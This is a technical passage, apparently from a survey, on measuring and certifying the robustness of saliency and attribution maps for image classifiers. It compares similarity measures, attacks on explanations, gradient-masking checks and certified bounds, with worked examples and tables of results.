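| Top-2 intersection | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Centre-of-mass shift | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Angular measure | 0 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| SSIM | 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Most people would probably consider the jump more serious, because it highlights a new part of the image. The top-2 intersection is the same for both changes, and the centre of mass moves less in the jump. The rank correlations are clearly lower for the jump, because a pixel fell from second place to last. They don't take distance into account, so Spearman's $\rho$ would still be 0.09 if the two pixels had been neighbours.

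On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, top-1,000 intersection and Spearman's $\rho$ can disagree almost completely. If the top 1,000 pixels keep their ranks and the other 49,176 are reordered at random, the intersection is 1 but $\rho$ is only 0.06. If the top 1,000 pixels swap ranks with the bottom 1,000 and the rest stay the same, the intersection is 0 but $\rho$ is 0.77. This is because rank correlation gives every pixel equal weight, and 98 per cent of the pixels are outside the top 1,000.

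An angular score of 0.10 means that the map turned by about 6 degrees, and 0.61 means about 36 degrees. Perpendicular maps score 1.41 and opposite maps score 2. Cosine distance is half the square of the angular score, so both measures always rank individual maps in the same order. But averaging over images can change how large the gap between two methods looks. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, adversarial training scored 0.21 ± 0.29 on the angular measure, and a penalty on the input gradient scored 0.11 ± 0.31. If the second number in each pair is the standard deviation over images, the mean cosine distances are about 0.064 and 0.054. Adversarial training then looks almost twice as sensitive as the gradient penalty on the angular measure, but only about a fifth more sensitive on cosine distance.

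The large standard deviations also mean that an average of 0.10 does not describe a typical image. The network trained with a large learning rate had a score of 0.10 ± 0.24. The same mean and spread would result if 15 per cent of the maps turned by about 40 degrees and the rest did not change.

### What the attack maximises and what the evaluator reports

The number of pixels that two top-k sets share changes only in whole steps, so it gives a search no gradient. The top-k attack therefore lowers a smooth substitute, the share of the total score that remains on the original top pixels:

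$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S_k} |z'_i|}{\sum_j |z'_j|}.$$

Wang and colleagues give this share as the definition of the top-k intersection they report, but the two quantities differ. On the six-pixel map, the share is 0.70 with no change, 0.45 after the shift and 0.40 after the jump, while the intersection is 1, 0.50 and 0.50. Comparing new results with theirs requires checking which one the released code computes.

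Scoring a top-k attack by cosine distance may understate how much an explanation can change. For CIFAR-10, the attack of Wang and colleagues targets 20 of 1,024 pixels, and the other pixels affect its objective only through the total. Many perturbations that would increase the cosine distance do not improve this objective, so the search is not directed towards them. The resulting cosine distance is still a valid lower bound on the worst case.

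Wang and colleagues also ran the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which gave quite different cosine distances from the top-k attack. For gradient maps of a CIFAR-10 network trained with IG-NORM, the area under the cosine-distance curve over several radii was 0.12 for the top-k attack and 0.03 for the targeted attack. An evaluator who ran only the targeted attack would have reported a quarter of the change found with the top-k attack.

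The choice of attack can also change a ranking. Wang and colleagues compared four explanations of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, including uniform gradient, a relative of SmoothGrad that averages gradients at points drawn uniformly around the image. By cosine distance, uniform gradient ranked third under the top-k attack (0.67) and first under the targeted attack (0.54). Since both figures are lower bounds, the larger one is the better estimate. Integrated gradients ranks first when the larger figure is used for each explanation (0.61), followed by SmoothGrad (0.62), uniform gradient (0.67) and the gradient map (0.72).

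Cosine distance is smooth except where an explanation is all zeros, so an evaluator who reports it can also use it as the attack's objective. Top-k intersection and rank correlation are not smooth, so for them a reasonable substitute is to run attacks with several objectives, score every perturbation by every measure, and keep the worst result for each image and measure.

### Sign, scale, resizing and k

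A pixel's gradient is positive if raising the pixel's value raises the class score, and negative if it lowers the score. If every entry of a map changes sign, its cosine distance from the original is 2, the largest possible. Taking absolute values first reduces that distance to zero. This is appropriate if the user sees only absolute values, but it also changes what a given score means. Two independent maps of Gaussian noise are almost perpendicular and score 1.41 on the angular measure. With absolute values, the angle between them falls to about 50 degrees and the score to 0.85.

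The effect is stronger for maps that are nearly uniform. If a two-pixel map changes from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1), its pattern reverses, but the angle between the two maps is only 11 degrees and the score is 0.20. Subtracting the mean from each map first would give a score of 2. This may partly explain why attention maps, whose entries are never negative, often get low scores. In the ordinary vision transformer of Mehrpanah and colleagues, attention was spread almost evenly, with an average entropy of 5.26 against a maximum of 5.27. A low score for an attention map does not mean the same thing as a low score for a signed gradient map.

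Multiplying a map by a positive constant changes the mean squared error but not the rank correlations, top-k intersection, centre of mass or angle. A training method that makes all gradients ten times smaller reduces the mean squared error a hundredfold even if the pattern changes as much as before. SSIM also depends on scale, because its formula includes constants, usually $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$ for values between 0 and 1. If a gradient map has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, these constants are much larger than the other terms, and SSIM stays above 0.99 even when the whole map changes sign.

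Scaling each map to length one solves this problem but creates another where the model's output is nearly flat. The gradient there is so small that a tiny change in it can greatly change the scaled map's direction. Dividing by the largest score is even riskier, because one outlying pixel sets the scale for all the others.

Wang and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input for three of their four explanations, so the perturbation can change the map directly. At their largest radius, a dark pixel can rise from 10 to 26 out of 255, which makes its score 2.6 times as large even if the gradient stays the same.

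Some explanations are coarser than the image. For a ResNet-50 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, GradCAM usually produces a 7-by-7 grid. Mehrpanah and colleagues enlarge every map to the size of the image before they scale it to length one. If the grid is enlarged by copying, each cell becomes a block of 1,024 identical pixels. The angle between two maps does not change, but a top-1,000 intersection then depends almost entirely on whether the highest cell is the same. Smooth interpolation spreads the scores over neighbouring cells and can also change the angle. Comparing the original GradCAM grids with a $k$ of a few cells is safer.

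The choice of $k$ also determines how much overlap occurs by chance. Two unrelated sets of $k$ pixels out of $n$ share a fraction $k/n$ of their pixels on average. Wang and colleagues chose 20, 80 and 1,000 pixels for their three image sizes, which is about 2 per cent of the pixels in each case, so the overlap expected by chance is about the same for all three. Tied scores are a problem when $k$ is large. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so on a picture with a black background the last places in the top $k$ may depend on how the software orders equal values.

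### A ranking that depends on the measure

The same CIFAR-10 experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters when the attack stays fixed. The figures, for the top-k attack on 500 images, are areas over a range of radii, so unchanged maps would score 3 on the first two measures and 0 on the others.

| Explanation | Top-20 intersection (higher is better) | Spearman (higher is better) | Centre shift (lower is better) | Cosine distance (lower is better) |
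|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51 | 1.85 | 2.93 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | **1.96** | 3.05 | **0.60** |
| SmoothGrad | 0.75 | 1.67 | **1.97** | 0.62 |
| Uniform gradient | **2.94** | 1.85 | 3.08 | 0.67 |

Uniform gradient scores best on top-k intersection, integrated gradients on rank correlation and cosine distance, and SmoothGrad on centre shift. But SmoothGrad is last on rank correlation, and uniform gradient is last on centre shift. Which of the three methods looks best therefore depends on which measure a paper reports.

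Some of these wins are more convincing than others. Integrated gradients beats SmoothGrad by only 0.02 on cosine distance, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. The top-k score for uniform gradient is high enough to need a separate check. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 2.94 and 2.98 under both attacks and all four training methods they tried, while scores for the other explanations varied widely. A score that close to the maximum gives almost no evidence about which training method is better.

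The four measures do agree on ImageNet, where uniform gradient ranks first, SmoothGrad second, integrated gradients third and the gradient map last under both attacks. This ranking is much better supported than any from the CIFAR-10 table.

### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that the standard measures penalize harmless changes. If a highlighted region moves by a pixel or two, a user sees the same explanation, but top-k intersection may fall sharply. Random noise then looks like a serious attack. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, random noise reduced the top-100 intersection to 0.54, while a deliberate attack on the centre of mass reduced it only to 0.56.

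Their replacement, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if it has a close enough neighbour in the other map. Let $N_w(S)$ be all the pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$. Then

$$\text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

On the six-pixel map with $k = 2$ and $w = 1$, the shift scores 1 on both precision and recall. The jump scores 1 on precision but 0.5 on recall, because the new highlight at pixel 6 has no original top pixel nearby. Most of the standard measures did not distinguish the shift from the jump. An evaluator needs both precision and recall, because precision alone would not detect the new highlight. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues average each pixel's score over its window before ranking.

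They also propose choosing top pixels that are spread out. The procedure takes the highest-scoring pixel, rules out its neighbours, takes the highest-scoring pixel left, and continues until it has $k$ pixels. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks. The last column gives the calculated LENS score for two unrelated sets of pixels scattered at random, $1 - (1 - (2w+1)^2/n)^k$, ignoring the image's edges.

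| Test | $w$ | Top-k intersection | LENS-recall | LENS-recall, spread-out pixels | Random scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top-k attack | 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-k attack | 1 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Flower, top-k attack | 2 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, top-k attack | 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 3 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

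On ImageNet, LENS-recall without spreading separates the attack from random noise well, at 0.28 against 0.85. With spread-out pixels most of that difference disappears.

The last column explains much of this. With $w = 3$, each top pixel covers a window of 49 pixels, so the windows of 1,000 scattered pixels cover most of an ImageNet picture, and even an unrelated map scores about 0.61 by chance. The windows of spread-out pixels overlap less than those of randomly placed ones, so their true chance score is probably higher. On this calculation, the MNIST score of 0.66 is no better than chance. But if the top 1,000 pixels form one compact block, their windows cover only about 3 per cent of the picture. A noisy, scattered map therefore gets a much higher LENS score by chance than a compact one. Scoring each map against the map of a different image would measure the chance score.

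Kamath and colleagues prove that the distance behind LENS never increases as $w$ increases, so a wider window makes every explanation look at least as stable. A higher score under LENS than under top-k intersection is therefore not evidence of robustness. The more important question is whether the comparison between methods changes, and sometimes it does. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to ImageNet pictures and explained two ResNet-50 networks with integrated gradients. The top-1,000 intersection was 0.26 for the ordinary network and 0.19 for the adversarially trained one. LENS-recall was 0.71 and 0.73, a small gap, but the ordinary network no longer had a clear lead. For plain gradient maps, the ordinary network was ahead on both measures.

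Kamath and colleagues tested their measure, LENS, against human judgement using pairs of maps from the Flower dataset. They report that 70 per cent of responses agreed with LENS and 30 per cent with top-k intersection. Their sorting of the answers favours LENS, because a response counted for top-k intersection only if the participant preferred the original map to the perturbed one. All other responses counted for LENS, including those in which the participant found the two maps dissimilar but both relevant to the image. The survey supports the claim that people often accept a perturbed map, but it does not show that LENS matches the size of the change they see.

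High LENS scores may partly reflect the weakness of current attacks. Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to target LENS-precision, but the new attack was weaker than the old one even when scored by LENS-precision. They conclude that attacking these measures may need fundamentally different ideas. An obvious candidate is to blur the map and lower the blurred scores of the original top region, which would give the attack a smooth objective.

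The right tolerance depends on the picture. Three pixels are trivial in a photograph of a dog, but in a shrunken pathology slide they might separate a tumour from the healthy tissue beside it. On a 28-pixel MNIST digit, a 3-by-3 window is about as wide as a pen stroke. An evaluator should therefore choose $w$ from the size of the smallest detail that matters, before seeing any scores, and also report results for $w = 0$.

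### Worst case, average case and probability

All of these measures score one perturbation at a time. An evaluator still has to decide how to summarise the scores of all the permitted perturbations of an image. The usual choices are

$$\max_\delta D, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\delta[D], \qquad \Pr_\delta[D > t],$$

where $D$ is the change in the map and $t$ is a threshold for a change that matters. Suppose that one permitted perturbation in a thousand turns the map by 90 degrees and the others do nothing. On the angular measure, the worst-case change is 1.41, the average is 0.0014, and the probability of a turn of more than 45 degrees is 0.001.

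Mehrpanah and colleagues report scores for both their attack and random perturbations. The table shows gradient maps of a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, averaged over 500 images. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Training | After the attack | After random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.23 |
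| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Under the attack, the map changes three times as much with sharpness-aware minimisation as with a large learning rate. Under random perturbations, the two are equal, and sharpness-aware minimisation now ranks above adversarial training. The result does not hold for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the average change was 0.04 with sharpness-aware minimisation, 0.01 with a large learning rate and 0.05 with ordinary training.

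In the last two rows, random perturbations again changed the map more than the attack did. If the attack was too weak on those networks, sharpness-aware minimisation's worst-case disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

An advantage of average-case scores is that they do not depend on a search. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate with a calculable margin of error. With 500 images and the reported standard deviations, the averages for sharpness-aware minimisation and the large learning rate are unlikely to differ by more than about 0.03, and a better search algorithm would not change that. However, the estimate applies only to the distribution of the samples. If an evaluator draws points uniformly from a Euclidean ball in 150,528 dimensions, half of them lie within 0.0005 per cent of the radius from its surface. To estimate robustness to camera noise, the evaluator would need to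 sample camera noise instead.

The probability of a large change is hard to estimate when such changes are rare. If one occurs in every million perturbations, plain sampling needs 100 million explanations to find about 100. Huang and colleagues, who use a genetic algorithm to search for the worst case, estimate these probabilities with subset simulation, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones.

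1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and measure the change in the map for each.
2. Set a threshold that the 100 largest changes exceed. The probability of passing it is about 0.1.
3. Start a random walk from each of those 100 perturbations. Accept only moves that stay within the radius and above the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 perturbations again.
4. Raise the threshold so that about 100 of the new set pass, and repeat until the threshold reaches $t$.
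5. Multiply the fractions that passed at each stage.

Six stages with a pass rate of 0.1 each give an estimated probability of one in a million, using fewer than 6,000 explanations. The estimate can be too low if the harmful perturbations lie in a small, isolated region, because the walks may never reach it.

An explanation can also be easy to attack even when a random perturbation is very unlikely to change it much. In the simple model of Ghorbani and colleagues, a one-in-a-million random perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image has only about five times the typical effect, while the most effective perturbation has 388 times the typical effect. A network could therefore pass a one-in-a-million test and still have explanations that an attacker can change at will.

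## Telling a robust explanation from a failed attack

When an attack barely changes an attribution map, either the map is stable or the attack failed to find a perturbation that would change it more. Researchers who attack predictions faced this ambiguity first. Many defences looked strong only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker, although harmful perturbations still existed. Researchers call this problem gradient masking.

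### The precedent in attacks on predictions

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their classifiers could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none proved it. Seven defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits each paper set. Adversarial training did not depend on masking, and its reported robustness held up.

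A gradient can fail because it is missing or wrong, as with the zero second derivatives of a ReLU logit. It can also depend on random draws, as with SmoothGrad, or vanish or explode in a very long computation. For missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues used the original network in the forward pass and a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. Using the substitute in both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. The usual softplus attack on explanations uses the substitute in both passes, so using it only in the backward pass is worth trying when that attack finds little.

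In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes masking in a CIFAR-10 network trained against one-step attacks at a radius of 16/255. The network correctly classified 71 per cent of clean images and 88.5 per cent of images perturbed by a one-step attack, but a 25-step attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Near each image, the loss rose sharply in the direction of the gradient and then fell again, so a single long step overshot the peak.

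### Adapting the warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should strengthen an attack, and that a direct attack should work better than perturbations transferred from a similar model. Most of this also applies to explanations, with the changes below.

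| Test | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Search separately at several radii | The change never falls as the radius grows |
| Allow any valid image of the same predicted class | The map changes almost completely, and at least as much as it differs between images of that class |
| Add steps and restarts | The score rises and then levels off, well above the random baseline |
| Try random and derivative-free search | The gradient attack finds a larger change |
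| Transfer perturbations from another model or explainer | The direct attack finds a larger change |

The unlimited attack test needs the most change when it is applied to explanations. With no limit on the radius, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, so every classifier should fail. An attribution attack has to keep the predicted class, so it can't use the grey square. But once the radius is large enough, it can use any other image with the same predicted class. If the maps of two pictures classified as dogs differ by 1.3 on the angular measure and an unlimited attack on one of them reaches only 0.4, the search has failed.

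Comparing the maps of different images also protects against blaming a weak attack when the explanation itself can barely change. The input gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so no attack can change it. Attention maps can be similarly hard to change. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change in a softmax attention layer shrinks as the lowest entropy its attention can reach rises towards that of uniform attention. In both cases, the maps of different images are also nearly alike, which shows that a weak attack is not the reason for the small change, and that the maps reveal little about any particular image.

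For the radius test, each search has to start afresh. Starting from the best perturbation at the previous radius, as an evaluator should do for the final scores, prevents the scores from ever falling, which hides the drop that would indicate a failed attack. Scores that level off can also mislead, because an attack whose gradient is exactly zero scores zero at every radius.

Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 random points. The evaluator should compare the attack's result with the largest change among these points, since exceeding the average change is too easy. If the attack produces a smaller change than even the average, as happened for some networks in the experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the evaluator should investigate before interpreting the attack's score, starting with whether the attack and the random sampling used the same radius.

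An attack can pass the original tests and still be far too weak. This happened with one of the networks that Gomes tested, which was trained with limits on the size of its weight updates.

| Attack on predictions | Radius | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 8/255 | 54 |
| Black-box search | 8/255 | 41 |
| 25 steps | 8/255 | 11.5 |
| 25 steps | 16/255 | 4 |
| 25 steps | Unlimited | 0 |
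| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 0 |

The 25-step attack beat the one-step and black-box attacks, improved as the radius grew, and succeeded every time when the radius was unlimited. Yet AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, reduced accuracy to zero at the original radius. The only hint that the 25-step attack was too weak was the wide gap between the one-step attack and the stronger ones, which Gomes proposes as a further warning sign.

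### Transferred perturbations

A perturbation found by attacking one explainer or model is also a valid candidate for attacking another, provided it stays within the radius and keeps the predicted class. Testing transferred perturbations therefore extends the search with little extra compute.

Wang and colleagues perturbed 200 ImageNet images using the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The perturbations were aimed at the input gradient, and they changed integrated gradients much more than they changed SmoothGrad. Uniform gradient was also robust to them. Wang and colleagues conclude that smoother geometry lowers the risk that an attack on one explanation method transfers to another.

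The conclusion is plausible, since averaging should weaken the effect of a perturbation that exploits a sharp local feature. But the transfer result gives only a lower bound on SmoothGrad's vulnerability, which a direct attack should exceed. If the direct attack did worse, the evaluator would know that the attack was flawed.

Transfer also depends on the pair of methods. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, attacked guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. In tests on 100 images with a VGG-16 network, the perturbations were much less effective against layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores measured how much closer the map had moved to the attacker's chosen target, so a map could score zero and still have changed a great deal.

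Because the attacks transferred poorly, they averaged the maps of three methods. They then let an attacker who knew the exact mixture attack the average directly, and it still resisted better than any single method they tried. This test is much more convincing than the transfer experiment because the attack targeted the map that the user would see.

### Certificates from interval arithmetic

The tests so far can expose a bad attack, but they cannot show that no good attack exists. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas defending it means showing that no attack can succeed. A certificate does this by proving an upper bound on how much the explanation can change.

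In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute such a bound for the input gradient by tracking ranges of values forward and backward through the network.

1. Give each input value the interval $[x_i - r,\, x_i + r]$.
2. In the forward pass, compute the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take.
3. From these, work out the possible range of each activation's derivative.
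4. In the backward pass, combine the derivative ranges with the weights, always keeping the lowest and highest possible result.
5. The output is an interval for every entry of the gradient map. Taking the end farther from the original value in each entry gives the upper bound.

The single neuron $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 1)$ has a gradient of 6 at $x = 0.4$. Within a radius of 0.05, the value inside the ReLU runs from 0.05 to 0.35. It is always positive, so the derivative of the ReLU is always 1 and the gradient cannot change. Within a radius of 0.1, the value runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The derivative can now be 0 or 1, so the gradient lies between 0 and 6 and the bound on the change is 6. This bound is exact because the gradient is 0 at $x = 0.3$.

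With more neurons, the bound is usually too high, because interval arithmetic treats each neuron's range as independent of the others. Two functions illustrate this at $x = 0.05$ with a radius of 0.1. The first, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, equals $x$. The second, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, equals the absolute value of $x$.

| Function | Attack using the computed gradient | True worst-case change | Interval bound |
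|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\lvert x \rvert$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The slope of the first function is always 1. But each neuron can be on or off within the radius, and the interval method allows both to be off (slope 0) or both on (slope 2). The slope of the second function actually flips from 1 to −1. An attack that relies on ReLU's zero second derivatives finds no change in slope in either case. Someone who saw only an attack value of zero and a bound above zero could not tell the stable function from the one whose explanation reverses.

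Wicker and colleagues met this situation on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 28-by-28 chest x-rays with two possible diagnoses. Their attacker tried to move the explanation into a small square near a corner of the image, changing each pixel by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network resisted the attack well, yet they could not certify it. For any test set,

$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \text{share truly robust} \;\le\; \text{share that resists the attack}.$$

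If the share of explanations proven robust is near zero and the share that survives the attack is high, the true share could be almost anything. The network may be robust, with intervals too loose to prove it, or the attack may have missed successful perturbations. The attack's gradient is then worth checking. Within a linear region of a two-class ReLU network, an attack that follows a loss gradient computed without a surrogate can change the map's length but not its direction.

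The method takes about as much computation as four forward passes, whereas exact solvers would give tighter bounds but take exponentially longer. It does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, and in networks as large as VGG-16 the bounds become too loose to be useful. Wicker and colleagues got useful certificates on the x-rays only by adding the width of the intervals to the training loss, which reduced accuracy by 3 per cent. This penalty favours both networks with stable gradients and networks that are easy to analyse with interval arithmetic, so a high certified score partly reflects training for that particular certificate.

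### The SmoothGrad bound

Smoothing leads to certificates that do not depend on the architecture. Wang and colleagues prove that if a model output $f$ never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, SmoothGrad with unlimited samples satisfies

$$\|A_{\text{SG}}(x+\delta) - A_{\text{SG}}(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Doubling $\sigma$ makes the bound four times smaller. For a probability, $F = 1$, but a logit usually has no upper limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most logit maps.

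At realistic noise levels the bound is very loose. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, which makes the constant 89. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, its SmoothGrad map can never be longer than $0.40/\sigma$, or 2.7, so no perturbation can change the map by more than 5.3. The theorem's bound passes 5.3 at a radius of only 0.06, which is 0.04 of a grey level per value for a 224-by-224 colour image. A sharper calculation, which is not in the paper, replaces the constant $2F/\sigma^2$ with $0.48/\sigma^2$ for probabilities and extends the useful radius to about 0.25, which is still less than a fifth of a grey level per value.

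The bound also limits the absolute change. If the original map has length 0.1 and is guaranteed to move by at most 0.5, it could still end up pointing in any direction.

### An upper bound that assumes local linearity

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, a separate group from Wang and colleagues, extend the curvature bound of the first section to other gradient-based attributions. If $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the attribution's matrix of derivatives at $x$, then

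$$\|A(x+\delta) - A(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\, r \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 \le r,$$

provided that the attribution is a linear function of the input throughout the radius. They replace ReLU with softplus to obtain non-zero derivatives. Unlike interval arithmetic, the calculation uses only the derivatives at $x$, so it cannot detect a sharp bend farther out.

The assumption sometimes fails. For one attribution-robust network, 6.2 per cent of attacked maps moved farther than the bound allowed on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In other cases, including most of the CIFAR-10 networks, fewer than 1 per cent did. These rates may be too low, because Wang and Kong used projected gradient descent for Euclidean perturbations, which they distinguish from the attribution attack they ran in the maximum norm.

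They also offer a corrected bound, $c\,\xi_{\max} r$, which no attacked map exceeded. To find $c$, they move the input a distance $r$ along the leading singular vector $v$ and measure the actual change. Substituting their formula for $c$ gives

$$c\,\xi_{\max} r = \max\big\{\xi_{\max} r,\; \|A(x + r v) - A(x)\|_2\big\}.$$

The corrected bound is therefore the larger of the linear estimate and the result of a one-step attack. An attack can only give a lower bound on the worst case, so the correction fixes any failure visible along $v$ but not failures in other directions. Both the original and corrected bounds are useful estimates of the worst case, but neither is a guaranteed upper bound for a curved network.

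### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee from repeated random noise. If an answer stays the same for most noisy copies of an input, it can be shown to stay the same for all inputs within some distance. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this to each pixel. They mark the highest-scoring $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, and repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the image. A pixel receives a certificate if its label is the same with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. The label then holds within a Euclidean radius of

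$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. The probability comes from samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

They applied the method to 12 explainers and five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. When they computed the maps at the input layer of a ResNet-18, the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and so did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. A pixel without a certificate may still be stable, because it can lack one either when it doesn't keep its label often enough under noise or when 100 noisy samples are too few to establish that it does.

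The certificates apply only to the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, so a doctor who sees the original heatmap has no guarantee about it. A certified map can also be uninformative. At the last spatial layer of the ResNet-18, the input gradient and guided backpropagation received many certificates because their maps were almost constant, grid-like patterns, but both methods located objects no better than chance.

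Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over a ball around the input. A small perturbation shifts the ball, and only the part that no longer overlaps can change the average. If no attribution in the region is longer than $M$, the average moves by at most $a = M V_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of the ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls. For the averaged map $h$, they then state that the cosine similarity is at least

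$$T = \frac{\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h\|_2^2 + a^2}}.$$

The limit on $a$ is sound, but $T$ is not a valid bound. It gives the angle for a shift perpendicular to the map, and a shift can also point opposite to the map. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = \lvert x \rvert$ is −1 left of zero and 1 right of it. Averaged over an interval of half-width 0.5, the gradient is 1 at $x = 0.5$ and −0.8 at $x = -0.4$. The map has reversed, so the cosine similarity is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.49.

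The correct bound is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|_2^2}$, and it applies only if $a$ is smaller than $\|h\|_2$, which corresponds to values of $T$ above 0.71. Wang and Kong report averages of at most 0.64 on MNIST and 0.30 on ImageNet, so the corrected argument guarantees nothing at those averages. They found no violation in 200,000 attacked images for each combination of radii on MNIST, but the failure of an attack is again only weak evidence that no violation exists.

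Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that earlier certificates require heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose soft stability, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for any attribution method. Useful guarantees are easier to obtain this way, but an attribution that is stable with high probability can still fail under rare perturbations, which a deliberate attacker might find.

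### Bracketing the worst case

An attack value $L$ and a certificate $U$ bracket the worst-case change $D^*$:

$$L \le D^* \le U.$$

An attack and a certificate bracket an explanation's robustness only if both refer to the same model, explanation map, distance, norm and radius. An attack on the plain gradient, for example, can't be paired with a certificate for its smoothed version. The norms often differ, because many attacks use the maximum norm and many certificates use the Euclidean norm. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a certificate for a Euclidean radius of 1 covers a maximum-norm radius of only 1/388. The certificate can ignore the predicted class, because a limit that holds for all perturbations also holds for those that keep the class.

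Method A is more robust than method B if $U_A < L_B$. If the intervals $[L_A, U_A]$ and $[L_B, U_B]$ overlap, the order is unknown. Wang and Kong's 2023 experiments illustrate both outcomes, though their upper values depend on local linearity. Wang and Kong attacked each image 20 times and averaged the results. Keeping the best attack on each image instead would have raised the lower values.

On CIFAR-10, with integrated gradients and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the upper value was 3 to 11 times the attack value for all six networks. In relative terms, the narrowest bracket ran from 0.07 to 0.23 and the widest from 0.015 to 0.16. All the brackets overlapped one another, so we can't use these figures to rank any two methods.

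The brackets are narrower on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.05. The table shows four of the six networks and uses the corrected upper value for the Euclidean change. TRADES + IGR combines a form of adversarial training with a penalty on changes in the direction of integrated gradients.

| Training | Euclidean change | Turn of the map |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES + IGR | 0.040 to 0.051 | 7.7° to 8.8° |
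| Adversarial training | 0.066 to 0.087 | 10.1° to 13.0° |
| Alignment with the image (Singh and colleagues) | 0.094 to 0.141 | 5.5° to 9.8° |
| IG-NORM | 0.118 to 0.179 | 6.6° to 8.8° |

By Euclidean change, TRADES + IGR is the most robust and adversarial training is second, while the brackets of the other two overlap. By angle, adversarial training is clearly last and the other three cannot be separated. Adversarial training therefore beats IG-NORM on Euclidean change but loses to it on angle, and their brackets do not overlap on either measure. The figures imply that the maps from adversarial training are only about a quarter as long as those from IG-NORM, so a smaller absolute change turns them through a larger angle. A stronger attack would not resolve this conflict, because only Euclidean change depends on the length of the maps.

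When the brackets for A and B overlap, showing that A is more robust than B requires a tighter certificate for A and a stronger attack on B. A stronger attack on A cannot help prove the claim, but it is the quickest way to find out that the claim is false.

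## Comparing methods that make explanations robust

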